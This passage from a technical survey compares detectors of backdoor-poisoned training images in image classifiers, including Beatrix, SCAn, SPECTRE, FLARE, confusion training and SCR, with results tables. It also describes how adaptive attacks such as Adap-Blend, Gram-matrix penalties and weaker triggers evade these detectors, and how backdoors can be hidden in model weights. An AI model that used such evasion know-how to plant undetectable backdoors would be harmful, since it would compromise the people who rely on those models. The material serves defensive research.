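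Ma and colleagues normally used 30 trusted images per class, but Beatrix still identified the infected class with eight. It also tolerated up to five poisoned images among the 30, probably because a few extreme values barely change a median.

### Testing the class

To decide whether a class is contaminated, Beatrix uses the deviation scores to split the class's images into two groups, then measures how much the groups' distributions differ. It does this with the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which can detect any difference between two distributions, given enough data. SCAn compares the groups' means instead.

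MMD starts from a measure of similarity between two representations, $g(x,y)=\exp(-\beta\lVert x-y\rVert^2)$, which is 1 for identical representations and close to 0 for distant ones. Let $A_{PP}$ and $A_{QQ}$ be the average similarity within groups $P$ and $Q$, and $A_{PQ}$ the average similarity between them. Then

$$\mathrm{MMD}^2=A_{PP}+A_{QQ}-2A_{PQ}.$$

If the groups have the same distribution, the three averages are equal and the result is zero. If images resemble their own group more than the other, it is positive. Beatrix uses a regularized version that works better for small groups of unequal size:

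$$\mathrm{RMMD}=\mathrm{MMD}^2-\lambda_P A_{PP}-\lambda_Q A_{QQ}.$$

The groups differ partly because Beatrix has just separated them by their scores. The decision therefore depends on comparing classes, as it does in SCAn. Beatrix computes the same index as SCAn from the median and MAD across classes, with the same cut-off of 7.39, so it also needs most classes to be clean. Ma and colleagues confirm that the index stops working in an all-to-all attack. In that attack, most of the raw RMMD values were much higher than those of clean classes in another model, but a defender would need such a model for comparison.

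### The objection to SCAn

SCAn assumes universal variation and a normal distribution, and under these assumptions the likelihood ratio reduces to the earlier formula $J=np(1-p)D^2$. Ma and colleagues object that this formula measures only the distance between the two groups' centres, so it is zero when the centres coincide, no matter how differently the groups vary.

Gram matrices also respond to the spread of each group. At $p=1$, if $x$ is a vector with mean $\mu$ and covariance $S$, the average of $xx^{\top}$ is $\mu\mu^{\top}+S$. The average difference between the clean and poisoned groups is therefore

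$$\mu_1\mu_1^{\top}-\mu_2\mu_2^{\top}+S_1-S_2,$$

which can be large even when $\mu_1=\mu_2$.

Their most useful evidence for this objection is an experiment that replaced RMMD with Mahalanobis distance and left the rest of Beatrix unchanged. On triggers that differ from image to image, the original found 41 of 43 target classes on GTSRB and all 10 on CIFAR-10, while the modified version found 33 and one. The CIFAR-10 result comes from only ten models, however.

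### Triggers that differ from image to image

The main test used an attack in which a second network generates a separate trigger for each image. The attack succeeded on at least 98.5% of images, but the classifier still labeled more than 80% of images correctly when they carried a trigger made for a different image. A defender therefore cannot expose the backdoor by copying a trigger from one image to another. The attacker trains the trigger generator together with the classifier, which requires more control than contributing training images.

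On GTSRB, Beatrix found 41 of the 43 target classes with six false alarms, while SCAn found 19 with 41 false alarms. On CIFAR-10, Beatrix found all ten with two false alarms, while SCAn found four with three false alarms. Beatrix also detected 99.0% of individual CIFAR-10 images with a trigger, compared with 28.6% for SCAn. The two detectors found contaminated classes about equally well when the triggers were ordinary and fixed, so Beatrix's advantage came mainly from the varying triggers.

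Ma and colleagues also tested an attack that hides a short text in each image as invisible noise. Across 20 models with 200 classes each, Beatrix found 17 target classes and raised no false alarms, while SCAn found eight and raised three. Activation Clustering found 18 but raised 33 false alarms.

An attacker who controls training can evade Beatrix. Ma and colleagues added a penalty that made the Gram matrices of poisoned images resemble those of clean images in the target class. With a moderate penalty on CIFAR-10, the attack still succeeded 94.6% of the time, and Beatrix's image-level TPR was 51.7% at an FPR of 1%. A stronger penalty reduced the TPR to 14.0% but also cut accuracy on clean images to 69.5%, which a defender would notice.

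### Shifts that one detector sees and the other misses

SPECTRE detects poisoned images better than Beatrix when many of them share a moderate shift. In the two-dimensional example, the poison lies five standard deviations from the clean centre, and SPECTRE finds nearly all of it. For normally distributed values, Beatrix's limits of ten MADs are about 6.7 standard deviations from the median. If an entry of the Gram matrix shifted by five standard deviations, only about 4% of the poisoned images would exceed the limit, and the entry would add almost nothing to their scores. Beatrix would need larger changes in other entries to detect them.

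Beatrix has the advantage over SPECTRE when each poisoned image's representation shifts in a different direction. Suppose 5% of a class is poisoned and the representations have 60 dimensions after whitening. A shared shift of 5 adds 1.25 to the average squared value along one direction. If each poisoned image instead shifts by 5 in a random direction, the poison adds only about 0.02 per direction, which is too little for SPECTRE to detect. Beatrix scores each image against clean references, so poisoned images do not have to shift in the same direction, and even a single one can score high.

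SPECTRE scores squared distances, so it can detect a group that has the same centre as the clean images but varies more in some direction. Ma and colleagues therefore go too far when they say that SPECTRE, like SCAn, uses only differences between means. For example, two features might have a variance of 1 in both groups, but a correlation of 0.9 among clean images and −0.9 among poisoned ones. After whitening, the poisoned group has a variance of 19 along the direction (1, −1), where the clean group has a variance of 1. SPECTRE would have more trouble with poisoned images that vary less than clean ones around the same centre, and so would Beatrix, because each of the poisoned images' values would look ordinary.

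Ma and colleagues did not test SPECTRE, but Yang and colleagues tested both SPECTRE and Beatrix on an attack that hides a different pattern in each image. On CIFAR-10, SPECTRE caught about four fifths of the poisoned images and Beatrix slightly more, although SPECTRE was given the target class and the number of poisoned images. Patterns with different pixels may still move the representations in a similar direction, which would explain SPECTRE's high detection rate. On CIFAR-100, however, Beatrix missed more than nine tenths of the poisoned images from the same kind of attack, even with 30 clean images per class.

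## Whether poisoned images must form a separate group

Most detectors that use representations rely on the poisoned images in a class differing, as a group, from the clean ones. Qi and colleagues call this the latent separability assumption and state it in two parts. In a network trained on the poisoned data, the poisoned and clean images of the target class form separate clusters, and the images of each other class form a single cluster. The first part lets a defender remove the poisoned images from the target class, and the second lets the defender identify that class. Clean classes with two natural groups, such as a person's baby and adult photographs, may not fit the second part, but the dispute is mostly about the first.

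A backdoor can work without the poisoned and clean representations forming separate clusters, so any gap between them is a by-product of training. The trigger only has to move an image's representation from the source class's region into the target's, because the last layer assigns the same label everywhere in that region. If the poisoned representations had exactly the same distribution as the target class's clean ones, the backdoor would still work, and no test on that layer could detect it.

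### Two explanations for the gap

Qi and colleagues suggest two complementary causes for the gap. The first is trigger dominance, in which the network learns an excessively strong response to the trigger because it has to override everything in the picture that points to the true class. Suppose a network assigns an image to the target class when some score is above 0, and that clean target images average +3 and source images average −3, both with a standard deviation of 1. A trigger that adds 12 to the score moves source images to +9, far beyond the clean group. A trigger that adds 6 moves them to +3, in the middle of the clean group, and the attack still works almost every time, so on this account the gap appears because the trigger raises the score more than necessary.

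The other cause is that the network learns to recognise the trigger as a shortcut, a task nearly unrelated to the object recognition it also learns. Training doesn't require it to represent a stop sign with a box on it in the same way as a genuine class 0 sign, so the two representations can be separate even if the trigger's signal is modest.

In TaCT, the trigger neither dominates, as overshooting requires, nor determines the label alone, as the shortcut requires. If either fully explained the gap, TaCT should close it, but on CIFAR-10 the gap only narrowed. An all-to-all attack also makes the label depend on the picture's content. Yet Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) found in *Reliable Poisoned Sample Detection against Backdoor Attacks Enhanced by Sharpness Aware Minimization* that Activation Clustering caught 97.8% of the poisoned images in such an attack on CIFAR-10, with almost no false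 alarms. Leftover features of the source class, which Chen and colleagues proposed as a cause in 2018, probably explain this.

None of these causes makes separation necessary. They describe what training tends to do when nothing in the data works against it.

### Poisoning that suppresses the gap

Qi and colleagues built poisoned training sets that discourage a network from separating poisoned images from clean ones. On these sets, a network that responded strongly to the trigger alone, or used it as a shortcut, would misclassify part of the training data. They tested two versions, Adap-Blend and Adap-Patch, on CIFAR-10 with 150 mislabelled images and a small network, ResNet-20. The table gives the share of these images that each detector removed, averaged over three runs, and the range across six other attacks.

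| Detector | Adap-Blend | Adap-Patch | Six other attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation Clustering | 0% | 0% | 0–100% |
| SCAn | 0% | 0% | 0–100% |
| Spectral Signatures | 13.3% | 10.0% | 53.8–98.0% |
| SPECTRE | 6.9% | 0% | 96.4–100% |
| Silhouette score of the true groups | 0.11 | 0.09 | 0.26–0.47 |

Without a defence, Adap-Blend succeeded 76.5% of the time and Adap-Patch 97.5%, while accuracy on clean images stayed within about half a percentage point of an unpoisoned network's. After SPECTRE cleaned the data and the researchers retrained the network, the attacks still succeeded 69.0% and 94.8% of the time, respectively.

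SPECTRE's results are the most informative. SCAn and Activation Clustering also missed an ordinary overlay trigger in this experiment, so their scores of zero on Adap-Blend do not alone show that the gap had shrunk. SPECTRE removed 96.4% of the images with the ordinary overlay, and 84.0% when there were only 50 of them, so the small number of poisoned images cannot explain why it missed Adap-Blend.

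Hiding the poison also makes the attack less effective. When Qi and colleagues gradually strengthened the part of the poisoning that suppresses the gap, SPECTRE's removal rate fell from 67.3% to zero, but the attack success rate before any defence also fell, from 89.0% to 74.1%. The attacks became much easier to detect when they used 1,000 poisoned images, presumably because the trigger was then too regular a pattern for the network to treat as a weak cue.

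The poisoned and clean images also never merged completely. When Qi and colleagues fitted a linear boundary between them using the true list of poisoned images, which no defender has, the two groups still had visibly different distributions around it. Attackers who control the training process have made the groups indistinguishable, but the researchers leave open whether an attacker who only supplies data can do the same.

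Adap-Blend hides less well in ResNet-18, which has 11.2 million parameters, than in the small network, which has 270,000. When Qi and colleagues used ResNet-18 in *Towards A Proactive ML Approach for Detecting Backdoor Poison Samples*, SPECTRE caught 90.2% of the Adap-Blend images and 77.8% of the Adap-Patch images on CIFAR-10. It also flagged about 1,000 clean images, or a fifth of a class, but flagging a fifth of the target class at random would have caught only about a fifth of the poison. On GTSRB, with the same architecture, SPECTRE caught no poisoned images from either attack. Whether poisoned and clean images form separate groups therefore depends on the network and the dataset as well as the attack. The failure of these four detectors also doesn't mean that others will fail, since Yang and colleagues' SCR detected Adap-Blend.

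### Looking in other layers

The detectors in the table read the last hidden layer. Hou, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *FLARE*, checked whether that is the right place to look. They poisoned 10% of CIFAR-10 with either a pasted patch or a slight warp and plotted 2,000 training images at several depths of a ResNet-18. In an all-to-all attack with the patch, the poisoned images stood apart at layers 6 and 10 but mingled with the clean ones deeper in the network. With the warp, an all-to-all attack left no clear separation in most layers. No single layer worked for every attack, so their detector, FLARE, combines them:

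1. Train a network on the suspect data and run every training image through it. Each layer produces feature maps, and the network already stores the mean and variance of each map for its own normalisation. Use these to convert every value into a measure of how ordinary it is, close to zero for extreme values in either direction.
2. Keep only the smallest number from each map, which marks its most unusual activation. For a map with mean 0 and variance 1, the result is 0.35 if the most extreme value is 0.5, and 0.004 if it is 3 or −3.
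3. Join the numbers from all layers into one vector per image and reduce its dimensions with UMAP.
4. Cluster the images of all classes together with HDBSCAN, a relative of DBSCAN that follows clusters through a range of densities, and split the dataset in two.
5. If the larger cluster breaks up too easily, leave out the last remaining layer and go back to step 3.
6. Flag the cluster that stays whole over the wider range of densities.

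(The published formula for step 1 lacks a square in its exponent. As printed, it would give unusually low values a high number.)

The method includes Step 5 because the later layers separate the classes, and ten tight clusters of clean images would hide the division between clean and poisoned images. Step 6 assumes that images sharing a trigger stay more tightly clustered than a mixture of birds, ships and trucks.

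FLARE needs no trusted images. It detected at least 95.7% of the poisoned images in 21 of 22 attacks on CIFAR-10 and 80.5% in the other, and never flagged more than 0.3% of the clean ones. The settings need some care, because raising the threshold in step 5 from 0.03 to 0.04 made it flag 33.9% of the clean images in one clean-label attack.

That clean-label attack also shows the benefit of clustering all classes together. It poisoned 10% of CIFAR-10 without changing any labels. That is 5,000 images, the size of a whole class, so the attack altered every image in the target class. The backdoored network's accuracy was 84.2%, compared with 94.2% for a clean network, as one would expect if it no longer recognised ordinary images of one class in ten. Activation Clustering detected none of the poisoned images, because it tests for two groups within a class and a fully poisoned class contains only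 one. FLARE, which clusters all classes together, detected all of them.

The comparison is weaker evidence against the last hidden layer than it seems. In the all-to-all tests, Activation Clustering caught almost none of the poisoned images and flagged about 10% of the clean ones, roughly as many as one class contains. Accuracy after retraining fell by nine or ten points, about what losing one class would cause. The method may have correctly split one class into poisoned and clean images, then removed the clean ones. The 97.8% that Zhang and colleagues measured on the same dataset and architecture also suggests that the last layer did separate the two groups and that the method chose the wrong cluster.

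Hou and colleagues acknowledge that FLARE still depends on poisoned and clean images separating somewhere in the network. Their main tests did not include Adap-Blend or Adap-Patch, and when they varied the poisoning rate, the lowest they tried was 2%, well above the 0.3% at which those attacks were best hidden. FLARE searches more layers for a gap between poisoned and clean images, but their tests do not show that a gap remains when an attacker tries to remove it.

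Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Gradient based Poisoned Sample Detection Against Backdoor Attacks*, compare the directions of gradients instead of the locations of representations. They observed that backdoored networks often map very different poisoned and clean images of the target class to similar activations. The gradients for two such images can still point in different directions.

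### Confusion training

A defender who trains the network in the ordinary way lets the attacker decide how visible the poison will be. Qi and colleagues want defenders to use their control over training. They prove that the best detection achievable over all training procedures is at least as good as the best achievable with ordinary training. This is true because ordinary training is one of those procedures, so the result does not show that any particular alternative is better.

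Their own alternative is confusion training, which tries to make the network forget everything except the backdoor:

1. Train a network normally on the suspect data, so that it learns the backdoor if there is one.
2. Continue training on two batches at a time. One comes from the suspect data with its given labels. The other comes from a small trusted set, with random wrong labels.
3. Give the wrongly labelled batch more weight, by minimising

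$$\frac{\ell_{\text{suspect}}+(\lambda-1)\,\ell_{\text{confusion}}}{\lambda},\qquad \lambda-1>1.$$

4. After each round, discard some of the suspect images with the highest loss and repeat with the rest.
5. Flag the training images whose given label the final network still predicts.

The wrong labels destroy the link between the shape of a ship and the label "ship". The trusted images carry no trigger, so the link between the trigger and the target label survives. The images discarded in step 4 are mostly clean, so the poison makes up a larger share of the remaining data with each round.

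Qi and colleagues draw new wrong labels at every step, because the network could otherwise memorise them and fit everything. They never draw the correct label, which pushes accuracy on clean images below the level of guessing, so with ten classes fewer than one in ten match by chance. The trusted images do not need labels, since the network from step 1 can supply them. The full method also uses a two-group test like SCAn's to find the target class and ignores flags in other classes, so it still relies partly on poisoned images forming a separate group.

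Confusion training caught at least 94% of the poisoned images in every setting tested, across eleven attacks on CIFAR-10 and nine on GTSRB. The table compares it with SPECTRE on the three attacks designed to reduce the gap between the representations of poisoned and clean images.

| Attack | CIFAR-10, SPECTRE | CIFAR-10, confusion training | GTSRB, SPECTRE | GTSRB, confusion training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
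| TaCT | 100% | 100% | 0% | 98.5% |
| Adap-Patch | 77.8% | 96.0% | 0% | 94.2% |
| Adap-Blend | 90.2% | 96.2% | 0% | 98.3% |

The method probably works on these attacks because they depend on images that carry the trigger but keep their correct labels. Confusion training makes these images impossible to fit, so the network can return to the simple rule of predicting the target class whenever the trigger is present.

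The false positive rate was at most 3.5%, which for Adap-Blend on CIFAR-10 means that about 1,700 clean images were flagged along with 144 poisoned ones.

If this account of the mechanism is right, confusion training should fail when the trigger's effect depends on what is in the picture, because the wrong labels destroy that information too. Hou and colleagues found that it did fail, catching between 0.4% and 15.5% of the poisoned images in their all-to-all attacks on CIFAR-10, and at most 10.5% when the attacker gave the poisoned images random labels. Confusion training also flagged 18.7% of the images in an unpoisoned Tiny ImageNet.

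Yan and You (2026), in *Backdoor poisoned sample detection via reverse forgetting*, have a similar aim. They make a backdoored network forget the clean majority quickly while reinforcing what it has learned from suspicious images, then separate the two by the entropy of its predictions. They report an average TPR of 99.28% and an FPR of 0.06% across four classic attacks.

### Sharpness-aware training

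Zhang and colleagues try to strengthen the network's response to the trigger instead of weakening its response to everything else. They first checked whether a stronger response helps detection. For each neuron in a layer, they measured how much its activation changes on average when the trigger is added to an image, then averaged the two largest changes. Across various attacks, detectors and poisoning rates, this average had a correlation of 0.71 with detection performance, so it accounts for about half of the variation in performance.

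A defender does not know the trigger and cannot turn up its strength directly. Zhang and colleagues therefore use sharpness-aware minimisation, a training method that other researchers developed to make networks generalise better. Ordinary training looks for weights $\theta$ with a low loss. This method looks for weights whose whole neighbourhood has a low loss:

$$\min_\theta\ \max_{\lVert\epsilon\rVert_2\le\rho}\ \mathcal L(\theta+\epsilon).$$

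At each training step, the program moves the weights a distance $\rho$ in the direction that raises the loss fastest, computes the gradient there, and uses that gradient to update the original weights. In networks trained this way, the few neurons most sensitive to the trigger became more sensitive, and many others became less sensitive. The silhouette score of the poisoned and clean groups rose from 0.19 to 0.32 for a pasted patch and from 0.28 to 0.54 for hidden patterns that differ between images.

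A limited proof shows that, in a two-layer network with two classes, one sharpness-aware step raises certain neurons' response to a poisoned image more than an ordinary step does. The proof covers only that one step and only neurons with a strong enough connection to the target label, so the evidence for larger networks is experimental.

The training also spreads the clean images out more. To counter this, Zhang and colleagues whiten the representations with a covariance estimated from trusted images and from training images that appear clean. They then run an existing detector as usual. The table shows the effect on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, 5% poisoning and 250 trusted images per class. The changes are averages over ten attacks, in percentage points.

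| Detector | Average change in TPR | Average change in FPR | TPR on Adap-Blend, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCAn | +3.2 | 0.0 | 92.5%, 97.3% |
| Spectral Signatures | +24.2 | −1.3 | 20.2%, 91.0% |
| Activation Clustering | +29.2 | +4.0 | 1.5%, 97.1% |
| SPECTRE | +29.8 | −1.8 | 24.1%, 65.9% |
| Beatrix | +85.5 | −2.3 | 6.2%, 99.9% |

The average gain is 34.4 points, but Beatrix contributes half of the total, and the other four detectors gain 21.6 on average. (Beatrix with this training is the SAM-Beatrix of the first section.) The training can also make detection worse. For a pasted patch, Activation Clustering's FPR rose from 0.1% to 13.3% while its TPR fell slightly. SCAn's high TPR on Adap-Blend needs caution because it flagged 10.5% of the clean images both with and without this training. That is about as many as one class contains, so SCAn may have discarded most of the target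 class without distinguishing poisoned images from clean ones.

Most of the benefit seems to come from the training rather than the whitening. For an overlay trigger, Beatrix detected 5.0% of the poisoned images with neither, 27.1% with whitening alone, 79.8% with the training alone and 99.8% with both.

The Adap-Blend results do not show that sharpness-aware training would reveal Qi and colleagues' smaller attack. The results come from about 2,500 poisoned images, whereas Qi and colleagues used 150 and found that the attack became easier to detect at 1,000. Averaged over all attacks, sharpness-aware training also helped at poisoning rates of 0.5% and 1%. At 0.1%, it still caught less than 60% of the poisoned images, though the attacks succeeded only 31.8% of the time.

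### A trigger as one more feature

Both kinds of training assume that a network treats a trigger differently from the ordinary contents of a picture. *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (2023) argues that nothing guarantees this. An attacker can choose a trigger that looks like a plausible but rare feature of the data, or leave the data alone and exploit a feature that is already there. In the ImageNet photo collection, a tennis ball is such a natural trigger. *EX-RAY* (2021) describes the same problem for methods like Neural Cleanse, which look for small patterns that change a network's answer. The eyes and beak of a junco, a small bird, can act as a trigger for the class "junco" in a network that nobody has attacked.

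The same dataset can arise with or without an attack. Suppose it contains a hundred photographs with a tennis ball in them. An attacker could have added them, or ordinary contributors could have happened to upload the same hundred. A detector that is given only the dataset must return the same result in both cases, so it is wrong in one of them, whatever statistics it uses and whichever layer it takes the representations from.

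The defender needs information from outside the dataset to tell a backdoor from a harmless feature. If the attacker changed the labels, a person can see that a stop sign has been labelled as a speed-limit sign. Trusted images can help by showing which features normally occur, although a set of 300 will lack many harmless features as well as the trigger. Otherwise the defender has to assume something about clean data, as SCAn does when it assumes that all classes vary in the same way. Latent separability is an assumption of the same kind. The argument rules out a detector that works on every dataset, but not one that works wherever its assumptions hold.

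### How strong a trigger the attacker wants

Flynn, Goldhirsh and colleagues (2026), in *When Stronger Triggers Backfire*, study a case simple enough to solve exactly. Two classes follow normal distributions with means $\mu$ and $-\mu$ and the same covariance. The attacker takes examples from the second class, amounting to a share $\varphi$ of the training set, adds a trigger of strength $\alpha$ in a direction $v$, and relabels them as the first class. The defender trains a linear classifier, and the number of dimensions grows in proportion to the number of examples. The trigger used at test time stays fixed.

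For a classifier trained with squared loss, and a trigger direction unrelated to the difference between the classes, the classifier's sensitivity to the trigger is approximately

$$h(\alpha)=\frac{a\,\alpha}{b+c\,\alpha^2},$$

where $a$, $b$ and $c$ are positive constants that do not depend on $\alpha$. Sensitivity rises, peaks at $\alpha=\sqrt{b/c}$ and then falls. Beyond the peak, the poisoned examples are so easy to fit that they hardly influence the classifier. Accuracy on clean data improves with $\alpha$ for a similar reason. The most damaging direction is the one in which the data vary least. Flynn and colleagues saw all three patterns in a ResNet-18 trained on two CIFAR-10 classes as well.

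They prove nothing about detection, but their constants imply that if $v$ is a principal axis along which the data have standard deviation $s$, the peak lies at $s/\sqrt{\varphi}$ or above. This is at least 4.5 standard deviations when 5% of the training set is poisoned and at least 10 when 1% is. An attacker who chose the training trigger only for its effectiveness would therefore produce a group far from the clean examples. The shift would be along an axis where the data vary little, so Spectral Signatures would tend to miss it and whitening would magnify it.

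However, a trigger at half the best strength keeps 80% of the sensitivity and would reduce the shift at 5% poisoning from about 4.5 standard deviations to 2.2. An attacker who wants to hide therefore loses little by using a weaker trigger, which is consistent with the modest losses that Qi and colleagues measured. The model also cannot show whether a deep network would merge the groups, because a linear classifier uses fixed features instead of learning a representation.

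### Backdoors that nobody can find in the weights

Some backdoors are provably undetectable, but the proofs concern a different attacker. In *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026), the attacker trains a network and hands it over. The network's first layer multiplies the input by a fixed random matrix that compresses $n$ values into $m$. The attacker generates this matrix together with a secret vector $z$, so that adding $z$ to any input barely changes the output. The distribution of the finished weights differs from that of an honestly trained network by at most about $\sqrt{m/n}$, ignoring logarithmic factors. When $m$ is much smaller than $n$, no test of the weights can reliably tell the two networks apart, however much computing power it uses. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, nobody without $z$ can efficiently find pairs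 of inputs that collide as closely.

An earlier construction from 2022 hid its backdoor only from efficient algorithms, and when users could read the weights, it could hide the backdoor only in networks with one hidden layer. The new result covers deep networks, but with restrictions on the later layers and on the inputs. Its backdoor makes two different inputs look alike to the network, rather than forcing a chosen label as backdoors in poisoned datasets do.

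This construction uses the same training data as the honest network, so there are no poisoned images to find. An attacker who only contributes images cannot use it, because they do not choose the random matrix. For a company that buys a finished model, however, the result means that even a clean training set does not show that the model is safe.

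## Subtracting ordinary variation image by image

SCAn learns one pattern of ordinary variation and applies it to every class, so a clean class that varies in its own way can look contaminated. Semantic Counterfactual Residualization (SCR), the detector that Yang and colleagues published in November 2026, instead computes a baseline for each training image from trusted images of the same class. This baseline estimates the representation that a similar ordinary image would have, and SCR subtracts it from the image's actual representation. If the class is poisoned, the trigger should leave a similar remainder in many images.

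### Rebuilding an image from trusted ones

In its standard form, SCR reads the last block of convolutional layers in a ResNet-18, before the network averages each feature map over its positions. In the version of the network usually used for CIFAR-10, this gives 512 maps of 4 × 4 positions, or 8,192 numbers per image. Let $r$ be this list for one image, and let $c_1,\dots,c_K$ be the lists for $K$ trusted images with the same label. SCR looks for the weighted average of the trusted images that comes closest to $r$:

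$$\min_{w}\ \Big\lVert r-\sum_{k=1}^{K}w_k c_k\Big\rVert^2\quad\text{with } w_k\ge 0 \text{ and } \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k=1.$$

What the average cannot reproduce is the residual,

$$e=r-\sum_{k=1}^{K}w_k c_k .$$

A two-dimensional example with three trusted images shows the effect. The trusted images are at (0, 0), (12, 0) and (6, 3), so the class varies mostly from left to right and its mean is (6, 1). A clean image is at (10, 1) and a poisoned one is at (6, −2).

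| | Clean image | Poisoned image |
|---|---|---|
| Representation | (10, 1) | (6, −2) |
| Distance from the class mean | 4 | 3 |
| Weights on the trusted images | 0, 2/3, 1/3 | 1/2, 1/2, 0 |
| Rebuilt representation | (10, 1) | (6, 0) |
| Residual | (0, 0) | (0, −2) |

The clean image is farther from the class mean than the poisoned one, so a defender who subtracted the mean would suspect the wrong image. SCR reproduces the clean image exactly and leaves a residual only for the poisoned one.

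The limits on the weights are essential here. If negative weights were allowed, the combination 5/6, 5/6 and −2/3 would reproduce the poisoned image exactly, leaving a residual of zero and no evidence of the trigger.

### From residuals to flagged images

Real clean images leave residuals too, since thirty trusted images cannot reproduce every detail of a bird or a truck. SCR therefore looks for a shift that many images in the class share. It fits a mixture of two groups to the residuals of each class and fixes the centre of one group at zero. In general form,

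$$P(e)=(1-\pi)\,N(e\mid 0,S_0)+\pi\,N(e\mid \delta,S_1),$$

where $\delta$ is the shared shift and $\pi$ is the share of images that have it. With thousands of numbers per image, the covariance matrices $S_0$ and $S_1$ have to be restricted in some way, for example to one variance per coordinate.

Because one centre is fixed at zero, the defender also knows which group is clean. SCAn needs a separate rule for this, such as suspecting the smaller group, whereas SCR takes the clean group to be the one that trusted images can explain, whatever its size. On CIFAR-100, poisoned images made up about 83% of the target class under the pasted-patch attack, and SCR still caught 99.4% of them.

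Next, SCR measures the strength of the shared shift in every class and compares these values using the median and the median absolute deviation, much as SCAn does with $J$. Only classes that stand out go on to the final step, where each image receives a score for how far its residual points along the shift. The simplest such score is

$$s=\frac{e^{\top}\delta}{\lVert\delta\rVert}.$$

In the example, suppose the poisoned images share the shift (0, −2). The poisoned image then scores 2. If the clean image were an unusual one at (15, 0), SCR would rebuild it as (12, 0) and leave a residual of (3, 0). This residual is longer than the poisoned image's, but the clean image would score 0 because its residual is perpendicular to the shared shift.

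To set the threshold for these scores, SCR leaves out each trusted image in turn, rebuilds it from the others and scores its residual along the same shift. The three trusted images in the example would score 3, 3 and −3. Two of these scores are higher than the poisoned image's, so a threshold set above them would miss the poisoned image. Yang and colleagues found the same weakness when they varied the number of trusted images per class from 3 to 50. When there were very few, the trusted images did not cover the class's variation and the threshold was unreliable. Beyond about 30, extra images mainly reduced false alarms.

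### The comparison with other detectors

Yang and colleagues tested SCR with 30 trusted images per class against the twelve attacks listed earlier on CIFAR-10, and against nine of them on CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet. It caught at least 98.2% of the poisoned images in every setting. On the unpoisoned versions of the three datasets, it found no suspicious class and so flagged no images.

*PSBD* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2024) tests how stable a network's prediction is under dropout, which switches off randomly chosen parts of the network. The method records the probability of the predicted class with dropout off, then subtracts the average probability of the same class over three runs with dropout on. The difference tends to be large for clean images, because the network loses features it needs and shifts towards another class. The network usually still responds to a learned trigger under dropout,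 so the difference stays small for images that contain one. The defender flags images whose difference falls below the 25th percentile of trusted images, which produces many false alarms.

The table gives the average image-level TPR, with the FPR in brackets. SCAn, whose results are in the earlier section, had an average TPR of 40%, 66% and 66% on the three datasets if a missed class counts as zero.

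| Detector | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCR | 99.71% (1.96%) | 99.87% (0.43%) | 99.81% (0.23%) |
| SPECTRE | 85.95% (3.09%) | 65.58% (0.59%) | 66.13% (0.29%) |
| SAM-Beatrix | 83.17% (5.01%) | 68.82% (5.05%) | 77.82% (5.04%) |
| Beatrix | 81.17% (3.88%) | 37.40% (3.73%) | 53.73% (10.55%) |
| Confusion training | 80.27% (2.84%) | 61.95% (1.31%) | 87.00% (1.23%) |
| PSBD | 74.07% (19.94%) | 54.76% (2.46%) | 53.02% (4.08%) |
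| AGPD (activation gradients) | 71.19% (4.08%) | 43.32% (0.18%) | 63.93% (15.77%) |
| FLARE | 41.25% (10.25%) | 52.69% (1.08%) | 33.26% (0.25%) |

Results for individual attacks can differ greatly from the averages. Confusion training caught at least 85% of the poison in eight of the nine attacks on Tiny ImageNet and none in the ninth. Beatrix's high average FPR on that dataset is also due to one attack, the pasted patch, where its FPR was 51.5%, compared with 5.1% to 6.1% for the other eight.

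TaCT and Adap-Blend are useful cases because both make poisoned images harder to separate from clean ones. The next table gives the TPR for each.

| Detector | TaCT: CIFAR-10 | TaCT: CIFAR-100 | TaCT: Tiny ImageNet | Adap-Blend: CIFAR-10 | Adap-Blend: CIFAR-100 | Adap-Blend: Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCR | 99.8% | 100% | 100% | 98.6% | 99.8% | 98.7% |
| AGPD | 95.2% | 0% | 98.0% | 97.0% | 94.2% | 97.7% |
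| Confusion training | 82.7% | 95.2% | 99.5% | 0% | 98.6% | 85.0% |
| SPECTRE | 91.8% | 85.2% | 89.0% | 83.4% | 17.2% | 56.0% |
| SAM-Beatrix | 91.0% | 17.6% | 79.0% | 64.0% | 78.6% | 29.3% |
| PSBD | 98.2% | 2.8% | 9.0% | 90.4% | 9.6% | 3.0% |
| Beatrix | 46.5% | 3.2% | 35.0% | 40.8% | 13.6% | 7.0% |
| FLARE | 88.1% | 0% | 0% | 1.0% | 0.2% | 0% |

AGPD comes close to SCR on several of these, but on Tiny ImageNet it flagged 36.0% of the clean images under TaCT and 33.4% under Adap-Blend, compared with 0.56% and 0.30% for SCR.

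SCR's Adap-Blend result on CIFAR-10 does not settle the dispute over latent separability. The attack used 500 poisoned images and a ResNet-18, whereas Qi and colleagues hid the poison best with fewer poisoned images and a smaller network. Yang and colleagues also did not test the rarer poison that SPECTRE was built to find, because poison made up at least about 9% of the target class in all their settings.

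### What each step contributes

Yang and colleagues replaced one part of SCR at a time and averaged the results over the same attacks. The table again gives TPR, with FPR in brackets.

| Version | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full SCR | 99.71% (1.96%) | 99.87% (0.43%) | 99.81% (0.23%) |
| Subtract the mean of the trusted images | 90.51% (0.58%) | 77.48% (0.01%) | 44.44% (0.04%) |
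| Subtract the mean of the five nearest | 80.08% (0.37%) | 88.36% (0.01%) | 65.56% (0.04%) |
| Subtract the single nearest | 18.13% (0.16%) | 0% (0%) | 0% (0%) |
| Score by the length of the residual | 70.23% (0.72%) | 15.97% (0.02%) | 25.48% (0.03%) |
| No class screening | 99.81% (47.07%) | 99.87% (56.22%) | 99.81% (63.03%) |

The 44.44% for the class mean on Tiny ImageNet is four ninths, the average a detector would get if it caught every poisoned image in four of the nine attacks and none in the other five. The baseline therefore probably matters most for finding the contaminated class, since a version that judges that class clean misses all of its poisoned images.

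One likely reason the single nearest image does so much worse than a plain mean is that many images in a class have the same nearest trusted image. Subtracting that image leaves its peculiarities in all their residuals, and these look like a shared shift even when the class is clean. If most clean classes show such a shift, the contaminated one no longer stands out.

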